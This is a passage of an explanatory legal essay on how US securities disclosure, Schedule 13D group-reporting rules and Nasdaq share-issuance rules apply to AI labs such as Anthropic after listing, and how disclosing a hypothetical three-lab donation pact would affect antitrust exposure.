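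When a company's publicity is doubtful, the SEC usually delays the offering or has the company put the statement in its prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing, and Google added the whole interview to its filing. Buyers can also demand their money back for a year after an unlawful offer. To avoid the problem, a lab can announce its pledge several months before filing or first disclose it in the prospectus.

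### When holders count as a group

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares to report it. Someone who may seek influence over the company must normally file a Schedule 13D within five business days, describing their plans and any agreements about the shares. Passive holders can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. People who agree, even informally, to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or selling shares count as one holder, called a *group*.

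Stockholders can count as a group even if they agree only to sell their shares. In *Wellman v. Dickinson* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that several large stockholders of Becton Dickinson, a medical supplier, formed a group when they arranged to sell their shares to one buyer. But in *Lowinger v. Morgan Stanley* (2016), the same court held that Facebook's underwriters and early stockholders had not formed a group through a standard *lock-up*, a promise not to sell for a set period after a listing. Lock-ups are an ordinary part of an offering and help keep trading orderly.

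Non-voting shares don't count towards the 5% threshold. The rule is meant to warn investors that control of a company may be changing, and a holder without votes cannot take control by voting. Snap told investors in 2017 that large holders of its non-voting shares would not have to file. Amazon and Google can likewise hold about 28% of Anthropic between them without filing a Schedule 13D. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed their stakes, but investors may not learn promptly if either later sells.

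Each of Anthropic's co-founders probably owns less than 5% of the Class A shares. Together they own about 1.68 billion, more than 5% even of all the shares outstanding, and they jointly control the Class F share. A joint filing seems prudent if they have also agreed how to vote or sell their Class A shares. Because they owned those shares before the listing, they could use the shorter form, due in mid-February 2027. Members of a group with more than 10% must also hand over profits from buying and selling the company's shares within six months.

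The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to act together, but the one share they control, which elects directors, is unlisted. Zinner reports that the trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when the final prospectus was published. If the trustees own no Class A shares, their discussions about directors do not bring anyone closer to the 5% reporting threshold.

A charity could cross the reporting threshold more easily than its trustees expect. If Anthropic's fund gave all its shares to one independent charity, they would generally become Class A shares and carry at least about 6% of that class's votes. The charity would still have to report if it signed the votes over to the chief executive, because holders must count voting shares they have the power to sell as well as those they have the power to vote. The chief executive would also have to count the same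 shares.

Suppose labs A, B and C each create a charity, and each charity holds 2% of the voting shares of all three labs. If the charities agree to sell a tenth of their shares every January, they form a group with 6% of each lab and must file a report for each one. If the shares were non-voting, they would not have to report. If each charity held shares only in the lab that created it, they would not form a group, because no two would own shares in the same company. The reporting rule does not forbid any of these agreements, but reporting one does not make it lawful under the Sherman Act.

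### What stock exchanges require

Exchanges let companies list with unequal voting rights but restrict later changes. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, bars a listed company from reducing the voting rights of existing public stockholders, for example by issuing a new class with ten votes a share. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule. Anthropic's registration statement said it would issue the Class F share immediately before completing the offering, so public investors bought their shares knowing about it. A lab could still create non-voting shares for a charity years after listing, because doing so wouldn't reduce anyone's voting rights.

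Nasdaq also generally requires stockholder approval when a company privately issues discounted shares equal to 20% or more of those already outstanding, and a gift is a 100% discount. If a lab has 100 shares outstanding and a charity owns five, the lab could give the charity just under 20 more without a vote, raising the charity's stake to almost 21%. If Anthropic's growth rule is read as compounding, raising the fund's stake from 5% to 15% would take only about 12 new shares. On the other reading, raising it to 41% would take about 61, and the lab would probably need approval if Nasdaq treated the steps as one plan.

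By contrast, Anthropic sold seven technology companies shares amounting to only about 2% of its stock, at the full offering price. Both the price and the size keep a sale like that outside the 20% rule.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. It does not need a majority of independent directors, but it must still follow Nasdaq's rules on voting rights and share issues. Shareholder approval, where those rules require it, would rarely be difficult to get, because the co-founders could supply most of the votes.

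### What the three-lab pact adds

If labs A, B and C sign a pact large enough to be material, each listed lab must tell its investors about it. If A owes nothing until B and C have signed, it must disclose that condition along with its promise to give away a share of its profits, because the condition affects how likely A is to pay. A would probably also have to file the contract. The SEC lets companies black out terms that are both immaterial and kept private, but the percentage and the condition are unlikely to qualify.

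An antitrust plaintiff could then download the agreement from A's filing on the SEC's website and, unlike the subscribers in *Twombly*, would have the contract itself. Courts also readily admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. All three labs would describe the pact in their own filings, and any difference between their explanations would help the plaintiff. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the terms unreasonably restrain trade.

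Lab A should also warn investors that a court might find the pact unlawful and refuse to enforce it. Like Amodei's remark about a waiver, this warning would not be an admission of guilt, though plaintiffs would surely quote it. Lab A might prefer to say nothing about its legal doubts, and companies generally need not accuse themselves of uncharged wrongdoing. As a federal appeals court wrote in 2014, "disclosure is not a rite of confession". But that principle would not protect Lab A if it told investors that it had chosen its percentage independently.

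The labs could not argue that securities law displaces the Sherman Act here. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit over how underwriters jointly sold new shares, because the SEC closely supervises that activity and the two bodies of law would have conflicted. The SEC supervises what labs tell investors about their donations, but it does not supervise how much they agree to donate.

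Disclosing the pact would give the labs one legal advantage, a stronger defense against late antitrust suits. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, but courts can extend that period if the defendants concealed the agreement. A customer who could have read the pact in 2027 would struggle to argue in 2040 that the labs had hidden it, although new overcharges might still support a new claim.
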